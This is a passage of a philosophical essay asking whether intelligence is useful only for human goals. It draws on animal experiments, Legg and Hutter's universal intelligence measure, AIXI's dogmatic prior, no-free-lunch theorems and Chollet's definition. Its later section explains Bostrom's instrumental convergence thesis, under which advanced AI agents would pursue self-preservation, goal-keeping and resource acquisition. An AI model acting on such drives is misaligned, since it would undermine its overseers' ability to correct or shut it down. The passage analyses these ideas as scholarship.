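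Breeding for one trait often changes others, so it isn't certain that the large-brained females survived because they thought better. They were also more inclined to explore and had a weaker hormonal response to stress. The researchers could rule out some other explanations, because the two kinds of females did not differ in body size or swimming speed, all the fish had plenty of food, and they were too young to be dying of old age.

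Thinking could plausibly have helped guppies by reducing the time they spent near predators. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is dangerous. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (2015) found that large-brained females spent less time doing this, perhaps because they learned what they needed sooner.

*Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (2022), a more recent experiment, compared the brains of females that had survived predators with those of females that had faced none. Survivors had relatively larger brains among large females, as expected, but relatively smaller brains among small females. Predators may hunt fish of different sizes differently, or small and large fish may escape in different ways. Either way, the advantage that the first experiment seemed to show is not general.

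Even if we take the first experiment at face value, large-brained females were only about 15 per cent more likely to survive the 13 weeks, and the large-brained lines produced about 15 per cent fewer young. Multiplying 1.15 by 0.85 gives 0.98, so the two effects nearly cancel out. This calculation is crude, since a real estimate of fitness would have to account for when the fish breed and die, but it helps explain why wild guppies don't all have larger brains. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that small brains do better where predators are few and food is plentiful, and large brains where predators are common and food is patchy.

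### Flies bred to learn

Brain size measures intelligence indirectly and not very well. *Bird brains* (2016) describes research showing that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki avoided this problem by breeding fruit flies for their ability to learn.

In Mery and Kawecki (2002), *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For a few hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which tastes bitter. The researchers then replaced both with fresh jelly without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavor that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly to avoid therefore left more descendants. The researchers varied which flavor was bitter, so the flies could not simply evolve a dislike of one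 of them. After 51 generations, the flies learned faster and had better memories.

So ordinary flies already carried genetic variants that could make them better at learning. If better learning were useful and had no drawbacks, selection should have spread those variants long before the flies reached a laboratory. Mery and Kawecki therefore looked for a drawback in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), testing how well larvae from the selected populations competed with other larvae for food. These larvae did consistently worse than larvae from populations not selected for learning. They didn't need the skill for which the researchers had bred their ancestors, so the drawback seems to come from having the ability, whether or not a fly ever uses it. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) reports that using the ability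 has a drawback too.

Later experiments tested the trade-off in reverse, by measuring learning in flies that had evolved other traits. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolß and colleagues found that flies whose ancestors had evolved long lives were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that had adapted to poor food over many generations also learned less well. It seems that when food is short, flies can do better with a weaker ability to learn.

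The drawbacks of better learning differ among insects, however. *What are the costs of learning?* (2019) studied parasitic wasps that had become fast learners within ten generations of selection. Measurements of their lifespan, fat reserves, size, eggs and offspring showed only modest trade-offs, and their brains were no larger than those of ordinary wasps. Perhaps some improvements in learning have few drawbacks, or perhaps the wasps were worse off in some way that the researchers did not measure.

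There is also evidence that learning can benefit an animal when no experimenter rewards it directly. Male fruit flies normally compete for females. The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment in which Kawecki and Brian Hollis removed this competition by assigning each male a single mate. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning, so competition for mates had apparently been maintaining their learning ability.

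### Comparing species

Experiments on guppies and flies can isolate a cause, but they cover only a few species in artificial surroundings. Comparisons between species cover many more, but they make causes harder to identify. Many of them test the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that a large brain protects an animal from change by letting it invent or learn new behaviour. For example, a bird that has always eaten insects might discover food in rubbish bins during a hard winter.

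People have unintentionally tested whether large brains help animals survive in new places, by introducing species to regions where they had never lived. Daniel Sol and colleagues found that introduced birds with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, and later found the same in mammals. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) extended the result to amphibians and reptiles. It held in six of seven regions of the world, but in Australasia species with smaller brains did better. The researchers suggest that resources there may be too scarce to support a large brain, which uses a lot of energy. Work on fish found no link between brain size and success after introduction.

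Cities are new environments too, and large-brained birds seem to do well in them. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* (2011) linked birds' recent moves into cities to relatively large brains and to differences in boldness within a species. Boldness isn't intelligence, so intelligence may explain only part of a bird's success in cities.

A changeable climate poses a similar problem. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) used brain measurements for over 1,200 bird species and satellite data on plant growth, and found larger brains in species whose surroundings vary more. Their reconstruction of the birds' evolution is consistent with brains growing after species moved into more seasonal regions. Alternatively, birds that already had large brains may have been better able to move there.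 A large brain would be useful in such places in either case, but the changing seasons would have caused it to evolve only in the first.

Intelligence is only one way to survive a hard winter. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019) points out that grouse have small brains yet live all year in regions with such winters. They can eat buds and conifer needles, which are poor food but easy to find, so they have less need to be inventive.

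The evidence on extinction is mixed. Alejandro González-Voyer and colleagues argued in 2016 that a larger brain indirectly makes living mammals more vulnerable. Large-brained species take longer to mature and have fewer young, so their numbers recover slowly after a loss. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (2022) examined the wave of extinctions that killed off mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large mammals. Among species of similar body size, those with larger brains were more likely to survive, and the researchers found no sign that slow breeding cancelled the advantage. A large brain may have helped mammals cope with hunters and a changing climate thousands of years ago, but may not be enough to protect slow breeders from modern guns and farms.

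The pattern may not hold in every group of animals. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation* (2021) looked for links between brain size and many features of marsupials' lives. The only clear link it found was that species with larger brains have smaller litters. This is a familiar drawback of larger brains, with no obvious benefit to offset it.

Humans played a part in many of these cases, as sailors, hunters or builders of cities. They created the new conditions but did not decide which animals would cope with them. People wanted to get rid of many introduced species, and some flourished anyway.

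### When does it pay?

A simple invented case shows why change and a long life should matter. Suppose that a bird eats red and blue berries, and that only one colour is nourishing. Each nourishing berry is worth one unit of energy, and the other kind is worth nothing. Some birds are born with a fixed preference, which is right with probability *p*. Over a life of *N* berries, such a bird gains *pN* units on average. Other birds can learn. They guess the first time, find out which colour is nourishing and always choose correctly afterwards, so they gain *N* − ½ on average. But growing the brain that makes this possible costs *c* units. Learning pays if

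*N*(1 − *p*) > *c* + ½.

Suppose the brain uses 5 units. If the nourishing colour almost never changes between generations, selection will have given the birds a good instinct, with *p* at perhaps 0.95. Learning is then worthwhile only for a bird that lives long enough to eat more than 110 berries. If the colour changes so often between generations that instinct is no better than chance, a learning bird breaks even at 11 berries. If the colour changes at random from one berry to the next, learning never helps, because experience is no guide to the next choice.

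So learning should help an animal when its world changes too fast for instinct but slowly enough for experience to remain useful. That fits the introduced animals and the birds of seasonal regions fairly well. It also fits Mery and Kawecki's flies, since which jelly was bitter kept changing, but slowly enough for remembering it to help.

The evidence about long lives is weaker. Mammals with relatively large brains tend to live longer, and a long life gives an animal more time to make up for the energy it spent growing a brain. But a large brain may also help an animal live longer, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. The relation is reversed in flies, where lines that evolved long lives became worse at learning when young. An animal with limited energy may be unable to both maintain its body for a long life and build a brain that learns well. The example ignores this possible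 trade-off because it treats *N* and *c* as independent.

Regardless of human goals, intelligence is least useful where food is scarce, where a simple habit nearly always works, or where an animal can make up for losses by breeding quickly. Most organisms probably live in such conditions, which would explain why Mayr could find so many that get along without intelligence.

### Whose goal is fitness?

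However, fitness may not be a kind of usefulness. Utility in decision theory represents an agent's preferences, whereas fitness only measures survival and reproduction. A guppy may want to eat, hide or mate, but it can hardly want to maximise its number of descendants, since it doesn't know there is such a number. Natural selection doesn't want this either, because it isn't an agent. Neither Mayr nor Sagan thought that evolution was working towards anything.

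A defender of the relativity claim could therefore say that the guppy experiment shows only that brain size affects how many guppies survive. Lasting longer benefits a thing only if it matters to that thing in some way. Hard pebbles last longer in a river than soft ones, but we wouldn't call hardness useful to a pebble.

One reply relies on biological function. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan hold that a heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts leave descendants that also had hearts. Pebbles have no such history. In this sense, learning can have a function even in an animal that wants nothing. But this history only explains why the ability exists, and a sceptic can still ask why it should make the ability good for the animal.

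It seems better to appeal to the animals' own goals. A guppy that darts away from a pike cichlid behaves as if it were trying not to be eaten. If it really is trying, whatever helps it escape is useful to it, even if fitness is no one's goal. Fitness is still good evidence of usefulness, because animals that pursued food, safety and mates left more descendants than those that didn't, so most living animals pursue them too.

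But an animal's goals can differ from what increases its fitness. A large-brained female guppy may live longer than a small-brained one but have fewer young, so her fitness may be no higher. If she is trying to stay alive and has no goal about how many young she has, her brain has still helped her. Contraception is a clearer example, because people use this product of human intelligence to have fewer children than they otherwise would, which is what they want. A calculation of fitness would count this against intelligence, even though intelligence is supposed to help people achieve their goals.

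The animal evidence therefore counts against the relativity claim only if some animals have goals. One can doubt that flies do, and perhaps that guppies do, but it is harder to doubt that chimpanzees do, because they make tools for later use, as Sagan reminded Mayr.

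## Can intelligence be measured without a human yardstick?

An organism's descendants can be counted without reference to human goals, but their number isn't a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth by this standard. They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies and computer programs, which IQ couldn't provide because it only ranks people against one another. After surveying definitions from psychologists and computer scientists, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as an equation.

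### The agent, the environment and the reward

In this theory, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. It can be an algorithm, a rat or a person pressing buttons. An environment receives each action and sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can. Different environments reward different things, so this one aim can cover many goals, just as a trainer can use the same biscuits to teach a dog to sit or to fetch.

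In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, a guess of two heads is right 81 per cent of the time, and a guess of one head only 18 per cent. A player who keeps count will notice this and switch to guessing two.

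An agent's score in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect there. To keep scores finite, Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so the rewards in an endless coin game would have to shrink. They also require that a computer could calculate the probability of anything the environment might do. This leaves infinitely many environments, which can't all have the same weight because the weights would then add up to infinity.

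### The weight 2^(−*K*)

Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. If simple environments have more weight than complicated ones, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average.

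The complexity of an environment, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it for a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, which prints a zero and repeats. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves it. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The full definition is then:

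universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*.

Complexity isn't the same as difficulty. An environment may be very intricate and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The equation ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. An agent that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, since this works in many environments. It still misses some simple patterns, such as a reward for alternating between two actions, which an agent that remembers one more step can find. An agent that also plans ahead scores higher still. On a playground slide, for example, it can climb for no reward in order to slide down, which brings more reward than resting at the bottom.

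Legg and Hutter claim that their measure is "in no way anthropocentric". They base it on computation, and every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so the idea doesn't seem to belong to any one culture or species. They also didn't design the measure to put humans at the top. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms, since much of the human brain deals with information from human senses. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe an experiment in which other researchers found that people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small, randomly generated environments.

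### The choice of reference machine

The measure depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. Suppose that agent A scores 1 in an environment whose program is 3 bits long and 0 in one whose program is 6 bits long, that agent B does the reverse, and that they do equally well everywhere else. Leaving out the score they share, A gets 1/8 and B gets 1/64, so A ranks as more intelligent.

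A second machine could run every program as the first does, except that the 3-bit program produces B's good environment and the 6-bit program produces A's. It can still run everything the first one could, so it is just as universal, but now B gets 1/8 and A gets 1/64, even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could depend on the machine, but took some comfort from a theorem that limits the difference between machines. If a program of *c* bits lets one machine imitate another, the shortest description of anything is at most *c* bits longer on the first machine than on the second. For a file of a billion bits, an extra 100 bits hardly matters. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 100 bits can change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. In the example, three bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

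### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) helped show how bad the problem is by examining AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out the whole calculation, but AIXI was supposed to be the ideal because no agent can score higher on universal intelligence if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

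Leike and Hutter start with any policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation, that a computer could follow. The policy could be to do nothing. They then describe an environment, which they call hell, that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once AIXI departs from it. Finally, they construct a reference machine on which the program for hell is so short that AIXI begins almost certain it is there. They call the resulting prior, AIXI's initial weights on the possible environments, dogmatic.

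Suppose AIXI gives the hell environment 100 times as much weight as all other environments combined. If it departs from the policy, its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because it can receive a reward only if it is not in the hell environment. If the policy is to do nothing and the expected reward for following it is even 0.02, AIXI does nothing.

Experience can't correct this mistake. As long as AIXI obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no hell, so nothing it observes counts against the threat. It could learn the truth only by disobeying, and it expects the loss from disobeying to be too great. A villager who believes that leaving the village is fatal is in a similar position.

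Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score as close as you like to the lowest possible value on an ordinary version of the measure, if the policy its prior keeps it following is bad enough. An ordinary AIXI can also score terribly if the measure uses a perverse machine, such as one that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's own first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. They also conclude that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on some machine, because the best agent on that machine would imitate it almost perfectly.

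Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective". That is fair if it means that the theory doesn't specify which universal Turing machine to use, but once someone has chosen one, the scores follow from mathematics. The theorems also don't depend on anything about human beings. A Martian using the equation would have to choose a machine too, and could make an equally strange choice. The theorems therefore refute the hope for a single universal scale, but they don't establish that intelligence is relative to human purposes.

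### Can a better choice of machine help?

An obvious reply is that nobody would use such a perverse machine. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, with few internal states and symbols. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but a rule that excludes them is hard to find. One could require that a machine and some standard machine each need only a short program to imitate the other, but then someone has to choose the standard. A dogmatic machine can also come close to meeting the requirement. If AIXI is to obey the machine's chosen policy whenever obedience promises more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Imitating the dogmatic machine takes more bits, because the program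 has to describe the policy, among other things, but a policy of doing nothing is easy to describe. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines without choosing a standard. He looked for a stable set of weights based on how easily all the machines imitate one another, but none exists.

Some practical evidence suggests that the problem isn't always so severe. Legg and Veness tested agents in environments made from random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They ran every program twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They used 10,000 samples for most agents. In the longest trials, the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that tracked only the average reward for each action up to MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that can run on a real computer. The results were much the same when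 they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, the order in which it delivered observations and rewards, or the time it had for each step.

These were all small changes to a single machine, and Legg and Veness call the result one data point. It is encouraging that the only machine they tried worked. However, they judged the measure partly by whether it agreed with their own expectations about which agents were more intelligent, so it could hardly have corrected a human prejudice. They also point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments involving lists, and that a very simple machine would give more weight to abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests.

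Another approach is to give agents more opportunity to learn. Legg and Veness think that very powerful agents would do well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments first. Leike and Hutter likewise trace AIXI's failures to its reluctance to explore. They describe an agent, BayesExp, that explores so much that its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the machine. But "best possible" here means the best the agent can do from wherever it has ended up. An agent that falls into a pit with no way out meets this standard, because nothing could do better from there. BayesExp must also take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

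### Simple environments dominate the score

Even with a reasonable machine, the weights are open to question. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, complains that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. The exact cut-off must depend on the machine, but there will always be one, because the weights sum to at most 1. Some finite set of environments must therefore have nearly all the weight, leaving infinitely many others to share the rest.

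This is less damaging than it sounds, because 100 bits can describe quite a difficult environment. When Legg and Veness inspected their random environments, they found programs of fewer than five symbols dull but could not understand many programs of 30 symbols. At a little over three bits per symbol, 30 symbols come to about 100 bits.

Alexander's complaint still matters if the tasks an agent actually faces are more complicated than that. Running a hospital probably can't be described in 100 bits on any natural machine. Someone very good at it gets little credit on this scale and loses a lot for being slow at puzzles. Favoring simple environments is reasonable as a guess about an unknown world, but success doesn't necessarily matter most in simple environments.

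### Comparing agents without weights

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, so this comparison can't replace weights. If two agents sometimes act differently, one environment leads them to a point where they do, then gives one of them the maximum reward for ever and the other nothing. Another environment does the opposite.

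Alexander proposes an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more there, regardless of the margin. The difficulty is counting infinitely many votes. For a finite number of voters, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any counting rule that meets some modest conditions makes one voter a dictator, so a single environment would decide every contest. With infinitely many voters, some such rules have no dictator, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can produce an explicit example of one. Different rules can also elect different agents. Alexander accepts this and suggests that the rules may correspond to different types of intelligence.

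Another way to avoid favouritism is to give every problem the same weight. This is possible if the number of problems is finite, but then intelligence makes no difference.

### No free lunch

Suppose two boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. There are four ways to fill the boxes, or in mathematical terms, four functions from two points to {0, 1}.

| Left box | Right box | Looking left first finds a 1 at once | Looking right first finds a 1 at once |
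|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each method succeeds on the first look in two of the four cases. After a second look, both have seen everything. So if the four cases are equally likely, neither method is better.

Learning doesn't help either. Of the two cases with a 1 on the left, one has a 1 on the right and the other has a 0, so seeing the left box doesn't help anyone predict the right one. Similarly, if all 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 100 boxes are equally likely, then after 99 ones in a row, the last box is still as likely to contain a 0 as a 1.

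Wolpert, who suspects that a high level of abstract intelligence usually lowers fitness, published "no free lunch" theorems for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. The theorems cover only a method's performance at points it hasn't tried yet, as he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Averaged over all problems with equal weight, a brilliant search method does no better than a random one, or than one that always does the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

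The theorem applies only under strict conditions, so it supports the sceptic less than it seems to. The sceptic could argue that if intelligence is useless on average, it must be useful only for some special set of problems, perhaps one that humans chose. Igel and Toussaint discuss a sharper version of the theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a finite set of functions, all methods do equally well on average if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points gives another function in the set. The four cases above meet this condition. For example, shuffling 0, 1 gives 1, 0, which is also in the table. If we remove the case with a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right, the condition fails, and looking right first finds a 1 on the first look in two cases out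 of three, while looking left first does so in only one.

The proportion of sets that are closed under permutation shrinks rapidly as boxes are added. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of the four functions, and 7 of the resulting sets are closed. With three boxes, 15 out of 255 are closed, and with four, 31 out of 65,535. Igel and Toussaint report that the proportion becomes negligible, and that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. They also extend the theorem to functions that are not equally likely.

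We can find out which problems the world contains by observing it, but not by counting sets, since the world wasn't drawn at random from a list of sets. If every arrangement of the world were equally likely, finding food in one place would give no clue to where to look tomorrow. The guppies and flies that learned faster than others could not have gained anything by doing so. People couldn't have either, so the theorem gives no reason to think that intelligence is useful only to humans.

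### Could the actual world supply the weights?

The strongest reply to all these results is that we don't need to weight every conceivable environment. The actual world has regularities that no human put there. Objects tend to stay where they are until something moves them, unsupported stones fall, and winter follows autumn. A measure could weight each problem by how often it occurs in the world. Such a measure could be objective, although it wouldn't be universal, because it would ignore worlds with different laws. Legg and Veness similarly think that if people use a complicated reference machine at all, it should closely resemble the structure of the real world. They didn't build one, because it would be much harder than using a simple machine.

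This deals with the dogmatic prior fairly well. An environment that punishes every departure from doing nothing is computable, but there is no evidence that we live in one, and plenty of animals have moved without being permanently punished for it. It also answers the no free lunch theorem, which requires a world without usable patterns.

People know the world's regularities only through human senses and human science, so they probably overlook some that matter to other creatures. That would make a human estimate of the weights inaccurate, but it wouldn't make the weights themselves depend on humans. For example, a pike cichlid's hunting habits affect a guppy whether or not a biologist has noticed them.

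Goals are a more serious difficulty, because an environment in this theory includes rewards. Physics determines what happens when a pike cichlid lunges at a guppy, but whether the outcome is a success depends on which fish's goals are used. The laws of nature therefore supply only part of each environment, and a measure also needs weights for goals.

One option is to count the goals that agents in the world have, but if bacteria have goals, theirs will outnumber all others. Another is to treat all goals equally. Intelligence could still be useful then, even though every goal has an opposite, because an agent that can find out whether warmth or cold is rewarded can do well in either case. The experiment with BF programs suggests this: when Legg and Veness reversed the rewards, the learning agents could see the new rewards and adjust, so they still did better overall than an agent that acted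 at random.

So learning can help with many opposing goals, as long as each goal lasts for a while, like the nourishing colour in the berry example. This makes the choice of weights less important, but still necessary, because two agents that both learn may be good at different goals. Which one scores higher then depends on the weight each goal gets.

How hard a problem is also depends on the body of whoever is solving it. Legg and Hutter mention that rats can learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. The same maze is therefore a different problem for a rat that can smell the reward than for one that has to look for it. The measure must also specify a region, because most of the universe is nearly empty. If places were weighted by volume, the measure would consist almost entirely of situations in which there is nothing to do.

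The reply therefore succeeds, but it gives us several related measures rather than one. For animals of a certain size and with certain senses that aim to avoid predators in the streams of Trinidad, facts about water, fish and light largely determine which abilities help. A different body, place or aim would require a different measure. None of these measures has to refer to humans, though humans could construct one for themselves.

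### Chollet's human yardstick

François Chollet, a computer scientist, prefers to use a human yardstick openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knows at the start (its priors), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from those it has already practised. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on his ideas, uses this definition.

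Suppose Ben and Carla become equally skilled at a new card game, Ben after 10 rounds and Carla after 1,000. On Chollet's definition, Ben has shown more intelligence, unless he already knew a similar game. Deep Blue was extremely skilled at chess, but its programmers had built in much of that skill. A test of skill alone can't distinguish a system that learns quickly from one that had a lot of help or practice.

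Legg and Hutter partly agree. Their measure favours agents that learn quickly from what they observe, since slow learners miss rewards, but they don't think the definition should include efficiency in using other resources, such as computing power. They argue that if a rat could reason as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is partly a dialogue about Chollet's definition. One speaker accepts that efficiency in learning skills is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that such a broad everyday notion can be reduced to it.

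On Chollet's definition, an intelligence score has no meaning until someone specifies the "scope of tasks" it covers, and he chooses tasks that suit humans. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new pattern. He tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge close to what humans have from birth, so that people and machines could be compared fairly. The blog post *chollet general intelligence test* reports that he considers this human focus legitimate and necessary, because a system without human-like priors might learn skills that are no use in a human setting.

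This is a good reason to use such a test, particularly for people who want machines that can help with human work, but it isn't a reason to think that intelligence is useful only to humans. The definition doesn't specify the tasks, and Chollet chooses human ones. A biologist could choose opening shells and hiding from eels instead, and replace human priors with what an octopus knows when it hatches. The result would measure how efficiently octopuses learn octopus tasks. We couldn't use it to judge whether an octopus is more intelligent than a child, because the two scores would come from different tasks and allow for different kinds of prior knowledge.

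## Is intelligence useful for goals that humans do not have?

If intelligence helped with nearly all goals, the difficulty of weighting them would matter much less, and the relativity claim would be false. Much of the case that it does comes from people who wanted to predict how artificial minds would behave. They couldn't assume these minds would want what humans want, so they asked what would be useful to an agent with other goals.

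### Intelligence without human goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a mind is places hardly any limit on what it ultimately wants, so a clever mind and a dull one could each have more or less any final goal. In his examples, an artificial mind wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever, and becoming better at planning would not change its goal.

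The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long.

A being could be highly intelligent and still not see counting sand as pointless. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance by booking all his painful dental work on Tuesdays. There may even be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but an agent could plan brilliantly without the ability to understand them.

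If Bostrom is right, intelligence can exist without human goals. But being compatible with other goals doesn't make intelligence useful for them. Red hair, for example, is compatible with any goal but doesn't help achieve most of them.

### Means that serve many ends

In his second thesis, instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that some things would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. He credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good reason to file their tax returns without feeling an urge to do so.

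His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, and acquiring better technology and more resources. It also includes improving one's own cognition, which is the most relevant item here. An agent that reasons better tends to make better decisions, so it is more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

The same argument applies to information. Suppose a hiker knows that a flood has blocked one of two paths to a hut, but not which. Learning which path is open is useful because it raises her chance of reaching the hut from 50% to 100%. Learning the river's name has no value here, because it wouldn't change her choice. In the standard model, information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore it.

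Bostrom doesn't claim that more intelligence always helps. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Thinking also takes time and energy, which may outweigh the benefit of better decisions. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Some agents may want not to know certain things, like people who avoid hearing the score before they watch a match. Some errors also do no harm. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but it has little reason to correct those beliefs if it never meets a bookmaker who would exploit them.

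An agent that relies on expert advice still benefits from the expert's intelligence, so this exception is weaker than it looks. The sea squirt is a better counterexample, and it fits the experiments on guppies and flies, in which better brains or better learning came with drawbacks. Bostrom's argument therefore shows at most that intelligence has some benefit for most goals, not that the benefit always outweighs the drawbacks.

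### How much is a choice worth?

A small calculation shows how such a benefit can arise without any particular goal. Suppose an agent can foresee *n* outcomes and bring about whichever it likes best. Because we know nothing about its goal, we treat the value of each outcome to the agent as an independent random number, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

With one outcome, the average value is 1/2. With *n* outcomes, the values are like *n* points scattered at random along a line from 0 to 1. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, 1/(*n* + 1). The best outcome is the highest point, with one gap above it, so its average value is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1).

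| Outcomes the agent can foresee and reach | Average value of the best | Gain from one more outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.024 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.009 |

The calculation does not depend on what the outcomes are or what kind of creature is choosing. The gains are averages over all possible goals. The second outcome is worse than the first for half of these goals and adds nothing, while for the other half it adds 1/3 on average, which gives the overall gain of 1/6. The extra outcome never makes the agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it.

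The gains also shrink quickly, so even a small penalty for working out each additional outcome eventually outweighs them. If the penalty is 0.01, the agent should consider nine outcomes but not a tenth, which would add only 0.009. If it is 0.2, even a second outcome isn't worth considering.

Intelligence does not help with some goals. An agent that wants only for seven to be a prime number gets what it wants in every outcome, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. An agent whose only goal is never to compare two outcomes fails as soon as it uses its intelligence to choose. Other goals leave an agent no time to improve its intelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its own mind would delay the delivery.

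Gallow also describes a case in which an agent with an ordinary goal is better off knowing less. The agent wants paperclips, and it will soon have a chance to hand one over for nothing. Yesterday, a predictor who had studied the agent's program and is never wrong gave it 100 paperclips if it was going to hand over that one, and none otherwise. Before the agent chooses, the predictor will reveal the prediction unless the agent gives up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant.

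Suppose the agent always does whatever it would be most pleased to learn it had done. If it knows the prediction, it keeps the single paperclip, because the 100 are either already there or not. The predictor foresaw this, so the agent gets nothing. If it stays ignorant, it hands over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100. It then ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips, so it does better by giving up 90 to stay ignorant.

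This works only because another mind can read the agent's program and the agent can't commit itself. If it could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip, it would end up with 99 and have no need to give anything up to stay ignorant. Bostrom also warns that the standard model of information assumes that agents aren't transparent to one another. Among agents that can read each other's minds, knowing more could often be a disadvantage.

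### A theorem about power

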